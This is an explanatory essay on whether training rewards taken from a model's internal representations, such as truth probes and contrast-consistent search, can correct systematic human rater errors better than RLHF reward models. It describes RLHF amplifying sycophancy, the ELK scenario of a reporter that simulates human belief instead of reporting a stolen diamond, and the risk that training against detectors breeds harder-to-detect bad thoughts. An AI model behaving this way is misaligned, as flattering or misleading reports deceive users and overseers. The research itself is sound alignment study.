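# Rewards Read from a Model's Internal Representations versus Human Labels When Raters Are Systematically Wrong

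## Two sources of a training signal, and two kinds of rater error

A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across a very large body of human writing. In the later stages, together called post-training, developers push the model towards answers that people judge to be better, truer or safer. The best-known post-training technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human labels. A human label is a person's judgement that an output is true or false, or better or worse than another output.

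Some of the mistakes human raters make follow a pattern that a model can learn. One proposed remedy is to take the training signal from the model's internal representations of what is true or good. This may not help, because the model learned its concepts from human text, which may contain the same mistakes.

### From human labels to a reward

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. People can't judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would pick. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single score.

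In the Bradley-Terry model of preference, the predicted chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is A's score minus B's. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the recorded picks as closely as possible. If 70% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting score gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, whether or not A is correct.

Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model's score as a reward. The language model writes answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Lambert estimates that a single human preference in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars a prompt, while a judgement from another AI model costs less than a cent.

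### A score read from activations

A network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that uses these activations to predict some property, such as whether the statement the network is processing is true. The probe's score is a readout of the model's internals. Because this readout assigns a number to an answer, a developer can use it in the same reinforcement learning algorithm in place of the reward model's score.

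In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this to reduce hallucination, the fluent statement of false details. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a mid-sized open model from Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, first marked the factual claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not, then judged whether Gemma's attempts to retract or correct bad claims had worked. The researchers fitted probes to predict those verdicts from the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma. During training, Gemma proposed a retraction or correction for each suspect claim, and the reward was the probe's score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

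The full system, which used probes to flag doubtful claims and chose the best of 32 attempted repairs, hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Without that help at the time of use, the trained model's answers improved by 10%. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with the researchers' estimate of $344,000 for Gemini with search.

These probes still learned from labels, but the labels came from an automated system with a search engine. A probe trained on mistaken human labels would start from the same errors as a reward model trained on them. The two methods also work similarly, since a reward model also computes its score from an internal state through a small layer. However, reward-model training normally adjusts the whole network to fit the raters, while a probe can only use what a frozen network already represents. Prasad and colleagues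 consider that restriction an advantage.

A more ambitious version uses no labelled examples. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an earlier method of this kind, which answers yes-or-no questions from activations alone. Such methods look for latent knowledge, meaning information that someone can recover from a model's internal state whether or not the model's answers express it. Experiments are needed to measure how much latent knowledge there is beyond what the answers already show.

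### Errors that a vote removes and errors that it keeps

Suppose an experimenter knows the ground truth (the correct answer, independent of any rater) for 1,000 true-or-false items, and every rater gets 30% of them wrong.

If the raters err independently, voting works very well. The majority is wrong on about 22% of items with three raters, 8% with eleven, and less than 2% with 25. With 101 raters, it is wrong on fewer than one item in 10,000. But if all the raters err on the same 300 items, the majority is wrong on all 300, no matter how many raters there are.

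Individual raters are equally accurate in both pools, but agreement is higher in the worse pool. Two raters who err independently give the same answer on 58% of the items, while two who err together agree on all of them. A manager who judged quality by agreement would therefore keep the pool with the 300 permanent errors.

The mathematics behind the favorable case is the jury theorem, which dates from the eighteenth century. *Jury Theorems*, a survey of such results, states its two conditions, that voters are independent and that each is right more than half the time. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward one as the group grows. The survey calls the independence condition "highly problematic".

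A majority vote can fail even when some raters are right. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* gives the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, presumably because they remember a large and historic city in that state, and a minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. Asking more people only makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The same is true of any item on which a typical rater has less than a one-half chance of being right, so rater accuracy has to be tracked item by item.

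A systematic error is a rater error that someone could predict from some feature of the item, so collecting more labels does not remove it. It is less clear how much human error is systematic. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias", and that AI-written labels are the reverse. But the same book warns that raters favor long answers, certain formatting and flattery, and that these preferences easily pass into the finished model. Both can be true, because a bias that is small on average can still decide nearly every label within one narrow class of items.

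### Why a capable model learns the error

A reward model is trained to predict raters' choices, including their mistakes. When errors are independent, nothing in an item shows which raters will make one, so the best prediction is 70–30 in favour of the right answer, which gives that answer a score 0.85 higher. Systematic errors can be predicted from the item itself. If raters favour agreement whenever a user has stated a false belief, a network that can recognise such prompts fits the data better by scoring agreement higher on them. A weaker network that could not distinguish these prompts from others would have to treat the errors as noise, so a more capable reward model reproduces this kind of error more accurately.

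Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for sycophancy, a model's habit of endorsing what the user already believes. They prove that a reward model with unlimited data, and of the right form to match the raters' choices, gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of those choices favour agreement. Reinforcement learning then magnifies this bias. In their idealised account, training weights the starting probability of each answer by e raised to the power of β times its reward, where β is the strength of the optimisation. If a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and agreement earns one extra point of reward, the rate of agreement rises to 65% at β = 2 and 93% at β = 4. If the model almost never agreed to begin with, training would have little agreement to magnify.

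Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions with known answers, generated 64 answers per prompt that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers from a model and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the mistake grew with the number of samples on those prompts and shrank on the rest. This is good evidence that some reward models reward error and that optimising for their scores makes the error more common. It is weaker evidence about the raters, because the experiment did not trace the preference back to individual labels. Even if raters are the source, they might share the user's misconception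 or simply like a supportive tone.

### Dividing labelling error into parts

Survey researchers and psychologists have long treated an answer as a measurement, made up of a true value plus error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, carry this over to human labelling. On an underlying numerical scale, the label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t is

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

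Here μⱼ is the truth about the item. The term βⱼ is error due to the item, as when a claim is so ambiguous that it would mislead anybody. The term ρᵢ is error due to the rater. For example, someone without medical training may misjudge a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures every time it comes up. The term σᵢⱼₜ is error due to context, as when a tired rater gets a question about Venus wrong after answering it correctly earlier.

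Chew and colleagues tried the scheme on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither, and two months later the same people reviewed all the labels and the written reasons for them. When the researchers treated the consensus as the truth, differences between items accounted for most of the structured variation in error. The standard deviation (in log-odds) was 0.74 across items, 0.30 across annotators and 0.22 for context. The context figure is weak evidence because it compares two ways of scoring the same label, not two labeling sessions. These results depend heavily on what is taken as the truth. When the researchers instead compared each annotator's labels with that person's own later verdicts, the standard deviation across annotators rose to 1.19 and the one across items fell almost to zero.

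Averaging over many raters and occasions shrinks the context term and cancels individual raters' quirks, but it leaves μⱼ + βⱼ, plus any tendency the whole pool shares. More labels therefore cannot separate the truth about an item from an error that everyone makes on it. The case study has the same limitation, because its "truth" is the label that drew the most approval from the four annotators. If all four made the same error on an item, it would appear in the data as four correct answers.

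Even errors from the context term may not average out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in one direction for long periods. If the strained state is common and shifts preferences the same way, averaging across raters won't remove the error, even if the raters don't influence each other. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan to test it but has no measurements yet.

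### The question

If labels alone cannot expose an error that all the raters make, the correction has to come from another source, and the obvious candidate is the model's training text.

- An individual error is peculiar to one rater, and other raters outvote it.
- A pool error is common to the raters, but the training text corrects it somewhere, as any reference work does for the capital of Pennsylvania.
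- A shared error is common to the raters and to the training text.

The cause of stomach ulcers is an example of a shared error. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed ulcers mainly on stress and acid, but later research found that a bacterium causes most of them. If a model had been trained on text and ratings from 1975, both would have contained this mistake. A readout of the model's internals is most likely to correct pool errors and much less likely to correct shared ones. How many rater errors fall into each class is an empirical question.

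The question is therefore which signal is right more often on the items where raters are wrong, and whether anyone can tell without ground truth. The labels are all wrong on those items by definition, so the comparison is between a reward model fitted to the labels, which may smooth away some of the errors, and a readout, which may avoid the errors or repeat them. Overall accuracy can hide the answer, as two invented readouts illustrate on the 1,000 items from before, where all the raters are wrong on the same 300.

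| | Readout A | Readout B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 700 items where raters are right | 690 | 540 |
| Right on the 300 items where raters are wrong | 60 | 210 |
| Right in total | 750 | 750 |
| Agrees with the human label | 930 | 630 |

Both readouts beat the raters' 700 by the same margin. B corrects most of the raters' errors and A corrects only a fifth of them, yet anyone judging by agreement with the human labels would strongly prefer A. Looking only at the disagreements doesn't show which readout is better either. B differs from the labels on 370 items and is right on 210 of them, so always siding with B would remove 210 errors and introduce 160. Without some source of ground truth, no one could tell the corrections from the new errors.

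## The case for taking the reward from what the model knows

People who want to replace human labels with a readout usually argue in four steps:

1. Training on human feedback teaches a model what raters approve of, including their mistakes.
2. A model that predicts text by many authors gains from representing what is so, as well as what each author believes.
3. If the model already has a concept of truth, developers only need to point at it and don't need to teach it.
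4. Pointing takes few human labels or none, which leaves little room for the raters' mistakes.

*AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He thinks a system that perfectly learned and maximised the rewards they give would kill them.

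In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) make the same complaint about other kinds of training. A model trained to imitate people may repeat common misconceptions, and a chatbot trained for engagement may produce compelling falsehoods. They blame the training objective rather than a lack of capability, so they don't expect larger models alone to fix the problem.

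Yudkowsky agrees that systematic rater errors are a problem, but he does not accept a reward read from the model's internal representations as the solution. He argues in the same MIRI essay that nobody knows how to use a loss function to direct a system at particular things in the world. He also argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect, and this problem would apply to a readout used as a reward. The rest of the case for such rewards comes from people who are more optimistic.

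### What a text predictor gains from the truth

A model that learns to predict everything people write about Pennsylvania has to predict writers who think that Philadelphia is the capital. It could learn separately what each kind of writer says about each fact, or it could learn once that the capital is Harrisburg and then learn which writers get such things wrong. Keeping the fact separate from what writers believe also helps the model predict other text, because court records, bus timetables and reports from the governor's office are all consistent with Harrisburg being the capital.

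*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that truthful writers share certain features, as do untruthful ones, so a model can infer from the words so far whether the writer has a truthful or untruthful "persona". As evidence, the paper reports that a probe can predict whether a model's answer will be truthful before the model writes it, and that fine-tuning a model on one set of facts also made it more truthful on topics outside that set.

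How much could a model gain from this? Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, worked it out for toy texts that state two facts each, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ a text gives both answers correctly, and otherwise it gives two random answers. A model that can't tell truthful texts from random ones has to hedge on the second fact. Compared with a model that can tell, hedging costs log₂(1/ρ) bits on a truthful text and log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) bits on a random one. When there are very many possible answers, the average cost is

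H(ρ) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ))

This comes to 1 bit if half of the texts are truthful, 0.72 bits if 80% are, and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on such texts. The networks first memorised the facts. Over a longer period, their activations for truthful and random texts moved to opposite sides of a plane, so a linear probe could tell them apart. The simplest network did this by comparing the answer it had memorised with the answer in the text. If the two matched, they cancelled out and left a smaller activation vector, which the network's normalisation step turned into a more confident prediction of the next fact.

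The gain depends on falsehoods clustering in real writing. In a corpus of news articles with labelled events, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two event mentions from the same article were both "certain-false" 0.09% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. This is weak support, because these labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike didn't go ahead would count as false.

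A more serious limit is that the "true" answer in the toy texts is the most frequent one. If most of the texts had named Philadelphia, the network would have treated Philadelphia as the true answer. The experiment explains why learning to predict text can produce a feature that separates reliable from unreliable text, but it gives no reason to expect that feature to be right where most of the text is wrong.

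### Pointing at a concept

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretrained models already have rich representations of correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness, so developers shouldn't need to teach these concepts in post-training because "we can just 'elicit' them". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier experiments that models often have relevant knowledge before their outputs reliably express it.

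The difficulty is picking out the right concept. Paul Christiano and colleagues named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* recounts, they contrasted a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents, with a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence. The two give the same answer wherever people judge correctly, so correct human labels can't separate them, and wrong labels favour the simulator.

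Burns and colleagues looked for a property of truth that they could check without labels. A clear-cut statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be. They expected few other features in a language model to have this property.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts with a set of unlabeled yes-or-no questions. For each question, the researchers write one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". For "Are cats mammals?", the "Yes" text is true and the "No" text is false. They run both texts through the model and record its activations at the last word of each.

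The activations for the two texts differ both because one text is true and the other false and because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove the effect of the ending, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, then do the same for the "No" texts. For example, one activation might track the ending and always be 5 for "Yes" and −5 for "No", while another tracks truth and is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. If half of the texts in each group are true, subtracting the averages sets the ending activation to 0 and leaves the truth activation unchanged. If all the "Yes" texts were false, the subtraction would set the truth activation to 0 too.

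A linear probe then turns each set of activations into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true. Call this number p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. The loss for the pair is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence term, on the right, is zero when at least one of the probabilities is zero. Some invented outputs show why the method needs both terms.

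| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

Without the confidence term, a probe could minimise the loss by always outputting 0.5, which is perfectly consistent but useless. The consistency term is also needed, because a probe that gave every statement a probability of 0 would satisfy the confidence term. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average loss over all pairs. The final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 when p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2.

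A probe that outputs 0.2 for a statement and 0.9 for its negation has the same loss as one that outputs 0.9 and 0.2, although it gives the opposite answer. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues suggest a way to find out without labels. If two statements fall in different groups, joining them with "and" must give a false statement and joining them with "or" must give a true one, so the group that contains the "and" statement is the false one. For simplicity, their experiments instead reported the accuracy of whichever assignment scored higher on the test set.

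### What the probes recovered

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models, all small by today's standards, and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or choosing the likelier ending of a story. Across the five models that had not trained on most of the datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that split their answers evenly between the two options. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap. Changing the wording of the prompt also affected the accuracy of CCS only half as much as that of direct questioning.

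Some other results fit the idea of a single, prominent truth feature. Probes that CCS found on one dataset usually worked on the others, and the probe from Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other tasks. CCS sometimes did well when trained on only one pair of texts, although this varied a lot between datasets.

In the best-known experiment, Burns and colleagues used misleading prompts that put absurd answers ahead of each question, for instance that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A language model that has just read false text should predict more false text, even if it internally represents the right answers. With UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the prompts lowered the accuracy of direct questioning from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

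This looks like latent knowledge surviving bad outputs, but the evidence is limited. The accuracy of the other models' direct answers changed by about three points at most. A prefix of correct answers also had much the same effect as the absurd ones, so the unfamiliar format may have made UnifiedQA's answers worse. The result also depended on which activations the probe used. It was robust with activations from the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that processes the question. With activations from the decoder, which generates the answer, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

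If consistency under negation doesn't identify the truth well enough, researchers can add other constraints. In 2023 a team from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and elsewhere tried requiring similar scores for paraphrases and adding some trusted labels. They used models that had learned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The team fitted probes on easier questions in truthful contexts and tested them on harder questions in Bob's contexts. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one; guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over all layers, the best combinations scored 0.648, while a simple probe based only on labels scored 0.63. The negation term, which is central to CCS, made the results worse. The team called their empirical work "largely unsuccessful".

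### Labels that hang together

Wen and colleagues, with Burns among them, got much better results from a method that doesn't use activations. Internal coherence maximisation looks for a whole set of labels that support one another, and it scores each candidate set D by

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others, as a sum of log-probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked true, and α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D). The algorithm starts with about eight random labels, adds or revises one label at a time, and mostly keeps the changes that raise the score. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the final labels.

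This worked as well as fine-tuning on correct labels, both for checking school maths solutions and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On a task of choosing the more helpful and harmless answer, it beat fine-tuning on crowdsourced human labels. However, the "correct" answers for that task came from a majority vote of four people, so any mistake most of them made would have counted as correct.

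Blog posts gave a cleaner comparison. The task was to identify which of two posts a man had written, based on the bloggers' self-reported gender. Five annotators were right 60% of the time, while the new method reached 80%, the same as with correct labels. The model recovered something that people missed, but many of the annotators' errors may have been independent guesses, which a majority vote among more annotators would correct.

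The method also can't find a concept that doesn't stand out to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than random guessing.

### Searching a short list

Representing what people would say is useful to a language model, and that feature is about as consistent under negation as the truth is. Collin Burns responded to this problem soon after publishing CCS by arguing that the search doesn't have to find the truth on the first attempt.

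Burns's main assumption is that few features behave like truth. On a typical question, it may help a model to represent whether a claim is true and whether people would accept it, but rarely whether Bill Gates in particular would. A researcher could find one feature that satisfies the loss, look for another that is uncorrelated with it, and repeat this until no new features turned up. Burns expected to need only one to three more bits of information to choose among the candidates, which is enough for two to eight of them, and even ten bits would be enough for 1,024.

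Burns suggested using questions that only a superhuman model could answer to distinguish the model's own view from its picture of human opinion. The human-opinion feature should come out near 50–50 on these questions because people don't know the answers, while the feature for the model's own view should give confident answers. The test works less well when people are confidently wrong, as they often are about things they can't check, because both features would then give confident answers. It therefore needs questions on which people recognise that they don't know. A researcher who had identified the right feature this way could then apply it to questions where people hold misconceptions, provided it still meant the same thing there.

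Burns made this argument about future models. Burns guessed that the truth-like features in 2022 models might represent only roughly what a human would say is true. There may also be more candidate features than Burns hoped, since a later proof shows that features unrelated to truth can satisfy the CCS loss.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested the related hope that at least one of several prominent features is the right one. They combined up to 256 probes into an ensemble that scored each statement by a weighted sum. One test used politicians' statements labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method produced answers that matched the political leaning better than the facts, except ensembles built from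 the main directions of variation in the activations. Across all the tests, ensembles helped only partly. They also blend the candidate features, so these results don't show whether someone could pick the right one from a list.

### The same argument about values

John Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* applies similar reasoning to human values. A simulation of every molecule in a person would contain all the information about that person's values, but they would be hard to locate. Trees would also be hard to locate in a molecular simulation of a forest, yet neural networks trained only for prediction often have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees.

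Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and drops the rest, such as the position of each cell. A network with limited capacity has to rely on such summaries. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would contain a simple representation of human values, but has since narrowed the claim to the things people value and now leaves open whether values themselves are a natural abstraction.

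If a system already represents human values, training on human labels might teach it to use that representation, because using an existing concept is easier than building a new one. For this to work, Wentworth argues, the labels have to be good enough to single out human values, yet bad enough that the system can't work out how people produced them and model that process instead. He concedes that this "window may not even exist".

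Systematic errors in the labels tend to be a bigger problem than random ones, because the system can fit them by modelling the raters, and more data makes that easier. This is an argument for using few labels. If raters make a systematic error on 3% of items, a random sample of 20 labels has a 54% chance of containing no such error, in which case the system can't learn the error from it. With 200 labels, the chance is about 0.2%.

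Wentworth gave this route a 10–20% chance of working if the representation exists, and about 10% overall. The main worry was that developers would keep whichever systems looked right to them, which would reintroduce human error into the selection.

The case is stronger for truth than for values. The MIRI essay points out that a system's wrong beliefs get corrected because they lead to wrong predictions, but nothing similar corrects its goals. This objection is weaker against a readout than against Wentworth's hope about training, because learning to predict people's behaviour pushes a model to represent what they want accurately, even if the model doesn't pursue it. But text shows what people say they want and what they choose, and both can differ from what they would endorse on reflection.

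### Being right where raters are wrong

The case for reading the reward from a model's internal representations depends on evidence that this readout outperforms a reward model trained on human labels on the items raters get systematically wrong, and that worse performance on other items doesn't cancel the gain.

The original CCS experiments couldn't test whether a probe can be right where human labels are wrong. They used questions that people can mostly answer and scored the probes against each dataset's standard labels, so a probe that correctly disagreed with a label would have been marked wrong. Burns acknowledged that the work hadn't shown that anyone could distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say.

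## The case that a concept learned from human text repeats human errors

Sceptics have three reasons to think that a truth probe will often pick up what the model expects people to say, and not what the model represents as true:

- Human labels can't separate a readout of the truth from a readout of human opinion, and every systematic labelling mistake favours opinion.
- Models learn what "true" means from human writing. If nearly all of that writing repeats a mistake, there may be no separate concept of truth for a probe to find.
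- Someone has to choose which internal feature to reward, and biased labels favour a feature with the same bias.

### The diamond in the vault

The distinction between a direct translator and a human simulator comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. The report describes a hypothetical vault that holds a diamond and has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate, so an AI system runs it. The system includes a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that the camera would record next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

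Some sequences look good on video even though the diamond has been stolen. A thief might swap the diamond for a fake, or put up a screen that shows a picture of it. The predictor's internal state should still contain information about the theft, because the predictor needs that information to predict what the camera will show.

The obvious way to extract this information is to train a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can reliably label only the cases they understand, so training relies on easy-to-hard generalization, the hope that what the reporter learns from reliably labeled easy cases will hold on hard ones.

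To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with networks of linked variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person has a single variable for where the diamond is. A direct translator searches the predictor's variables for the diamond and converts its location into the person's terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from only the actions and the predicted video. The table gives each reporter's answer to whether the diamond is still there.

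| What happens | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves an obvious fake | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a fake that nobody could spot | Yes | No | Yes |

The first three cases can't separate the two reporters, and the label in the fourth penalises the direct translator for being right.

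Even a low error rate can matter. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and make a systematic error on 1% of them. A direct translator can't predict which labels will be wrong, so by the earlier formula for H(ρ), correcting its predictions to match the labels takes about 0.08 bits per label, or 800 bits in all. A perfect human simulator needs no corrections. If the direct translator were 300 bits simpler and training favoured simplicity, training would favour the translator with 1,000 labels, because corrections would take only 80 bits, but it would favour the simulator with 10,000.

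In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study agents that earn the highest possible expected reward however their environment changes. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every such agent gives the answer the evaluator believes, whether or not it is true. If the mistakes are unpredictable, honest answers may still earn the most reward. The paper also proves that when the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training may still produce an agent that copies the evaluator, unless the method has some way to choose between equally capable agents.

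The first result follows almost directly from the set-up, because the agent gets more reward for agreeing with the evaluator. The second theorem shows only that the bad outcome is possible, and real training uses limited data and doesn't produce perfect agents. Both results also concern training that depends only on behaviour, so they don't rule out a reward based on activations. But if developers fit a probe to human labels, they judge the probe by its answers, so the same problem applies to it.

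### Trying to rule out the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues test ideas through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would fail. They reject a method for a single possible failure, even an unlikely one, because they want something that works in the worst case.

Better labels don't rule out this failure. Someone who plans the tampering can correctly label videos that would fool other people, but the reporter could learn to simulate a cleverer person who thinks of every trick. AI assistants could help people understand more, but the reporter could then simulate people with assistants. It would still miss anything the predictor had learned that those assisted people had not.

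Penalties on the reporter's internal workings look more promising. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. However, a larger predictor may need a larger dictionary, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the simulator could be simpler if the predictor is large enough. Christiano and colleagues had more hope for a penalty on computing time, because a translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. They couldn't rule out that this would work with a cleverly designed dataset.

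In early 2022 the Center offered prizes for new ideas. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* list 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample published so far, which is a much lower bar than solving the problem. The judges described counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries. Three of the prize-winning ideas were:

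| Proposal | Why it might favour a direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's activations | True answers contain information that human opinion lacks | The reporter could encode information in answers that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon |
| Penalise sudden changes in the answer when the predictor's state changes slightly | If a thief puts up a screen faster on each attempt, a simulator's answer flips once the camera can no longer catch it | The predictor's state may not vary smoothly with the world, just as adding "not" to a sentence is a small change with a large effect |
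| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | An honest reporter should need only small updates at each step | A predictor may acquire a new way of predicting, for which simulating people is easier than translating |

These counterexamples show that each method could fail, but not how likely failure is. For one family of proposals, the judges expected the readout in practice to do something like direct translation in some places and imitate people in others. Such a readout might correct raters on one topic and repeat their errors on another.

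Language models learn to predict human writers during pretraining. If the network has already computed what people would say, a probe can report that without its own model of human opinion, so a penalty on complexity does less to rule out this "simulator". A "direct translator", which reports what is true, may be equally simple if the network also represents the truth as a single direction in its activations. In that case, a few wrong labels could be enough to make training favor the simulator.

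### What models learn to call true

Even a perfect direct translator can report only what the model represents, and the model may not represent some truths. A language model learns to use the word "true" from sentences that people wrote. Where nearly all writers share an error, as they did about ulcers in 1975, the model may gain little by representing the truth separately from what people believe. A feature for truth and a feature for human belief could then give the same answer.

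*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested something close to this by training small language models from scratch on maths. Each of 5,000 problems appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in another a single false rule produced the wrong answers to all problems of the same type. Krestnikov measured how each model divided its probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50%.

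With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the time. With a consistent false rule, it did so 49% of the time. In a similar experiment with models of up to 3 billion parameters, the figure stayed within about one percentage point of 50%. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, it preferred the false answer in 90%.

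The model also favored the correct solution less when it could learn to predict random-looking errors. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared. The correct solution's share was 43% in a model with 474 million parameters, compared with 55% when the errors were unpredictable. The drop may partly reflect lower confidence, because the correct solution was still more likely than the specific wrong one. Even so, the result is a problem for readouts, because systematic errors are by definition predictable.

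Krestnikov measured the models' output probabilities and didn't look at their activations. A model that has learned two systems of arithmetic may well have a feature that separates them, and a probe could find it. But if the text is evenly split between two consistent systems, nothing in it shows which one is correct.

### Evidence that nobody has put together

Real text is less symmetrical because it contains measurements, accounts of what happened when people acted on a belief, and arguments by experts who disagreed with the majority. A model that has to predict all of this may do better if it represents what is true, even where most writers are wrong.

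The discovery of Neptune, which Friedl and colleagues use to illustrate an unobserved variable, shows that such evidence can reveal something earlier books did not describe. Neptune is too faint to see with the naked eye, but astronomers calculated its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, using observations those books contained. When Johann Galle looked through a telescope in September 1846, he found Neptune about one degree from the calculated position.

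Two results hint that models can use evidence like this. One of Krestnikov's false rules changed only the first multiplication in each solution and left the rest correct, and the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 56% of the time. Perhaps correct arithmetic elsewhere in the text counted against the rule, though Krestnikov didn't establish the cause. Wen and colleagues' label-free method also did well on common misconceptions, and reference works explicitly correct many of these.

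Indirect evidence won't help in every case, however:

- The evidence may not be in the text. If astronomers hadn't recorded the positions of Uranus, no model could have inferred Neptune from their books.
- The error may shape the evidence. Doctors who think stress causes ulcers will ask their patients about stress and write down the answers, so their notes will seem to confirm the theory.
- Combining the evidence may not be worth the effort. Astronomers needed long calculations to locate Neptune, and a model might get most of the benefit by memorising how far Uranus strays from its predicted path.
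- The model may not connect the evidence to the relevant sentence. It could predict Uranus's position accurately and still treat "There is a planet beyond Uranus" as most writers of the time would have done.

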